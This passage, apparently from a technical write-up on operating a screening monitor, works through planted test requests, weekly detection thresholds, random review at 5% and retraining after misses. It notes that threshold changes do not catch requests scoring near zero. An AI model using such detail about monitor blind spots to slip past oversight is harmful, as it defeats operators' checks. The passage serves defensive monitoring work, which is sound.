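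If *q* for planted requests is really 95%, the first stage will escalate 275 or fewer only about 1% of the time, so a weekly test would give a false alarm roughly once every two years. If *q* has fallen to 85%, the test will almost certainly detect the drop.

Lowering the threshold and widening the margin work quickly, but they don't catch requests that score close to zero. Retraining takes longer and needs examples. The operator should keep some of the newly found misses out of the training data and add them to the planted tests. Otherwise the operator cannot tell whether the retrained screen detects the technique or only the requests it was trained on.

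Random review should stay at 5% for at least a week after the repair. At that rate, it would produce between one and two finds a week on average if *q* is 95%, and about 13 if *q* is 60%, so one week is usually enough to show whether the repair has worked.
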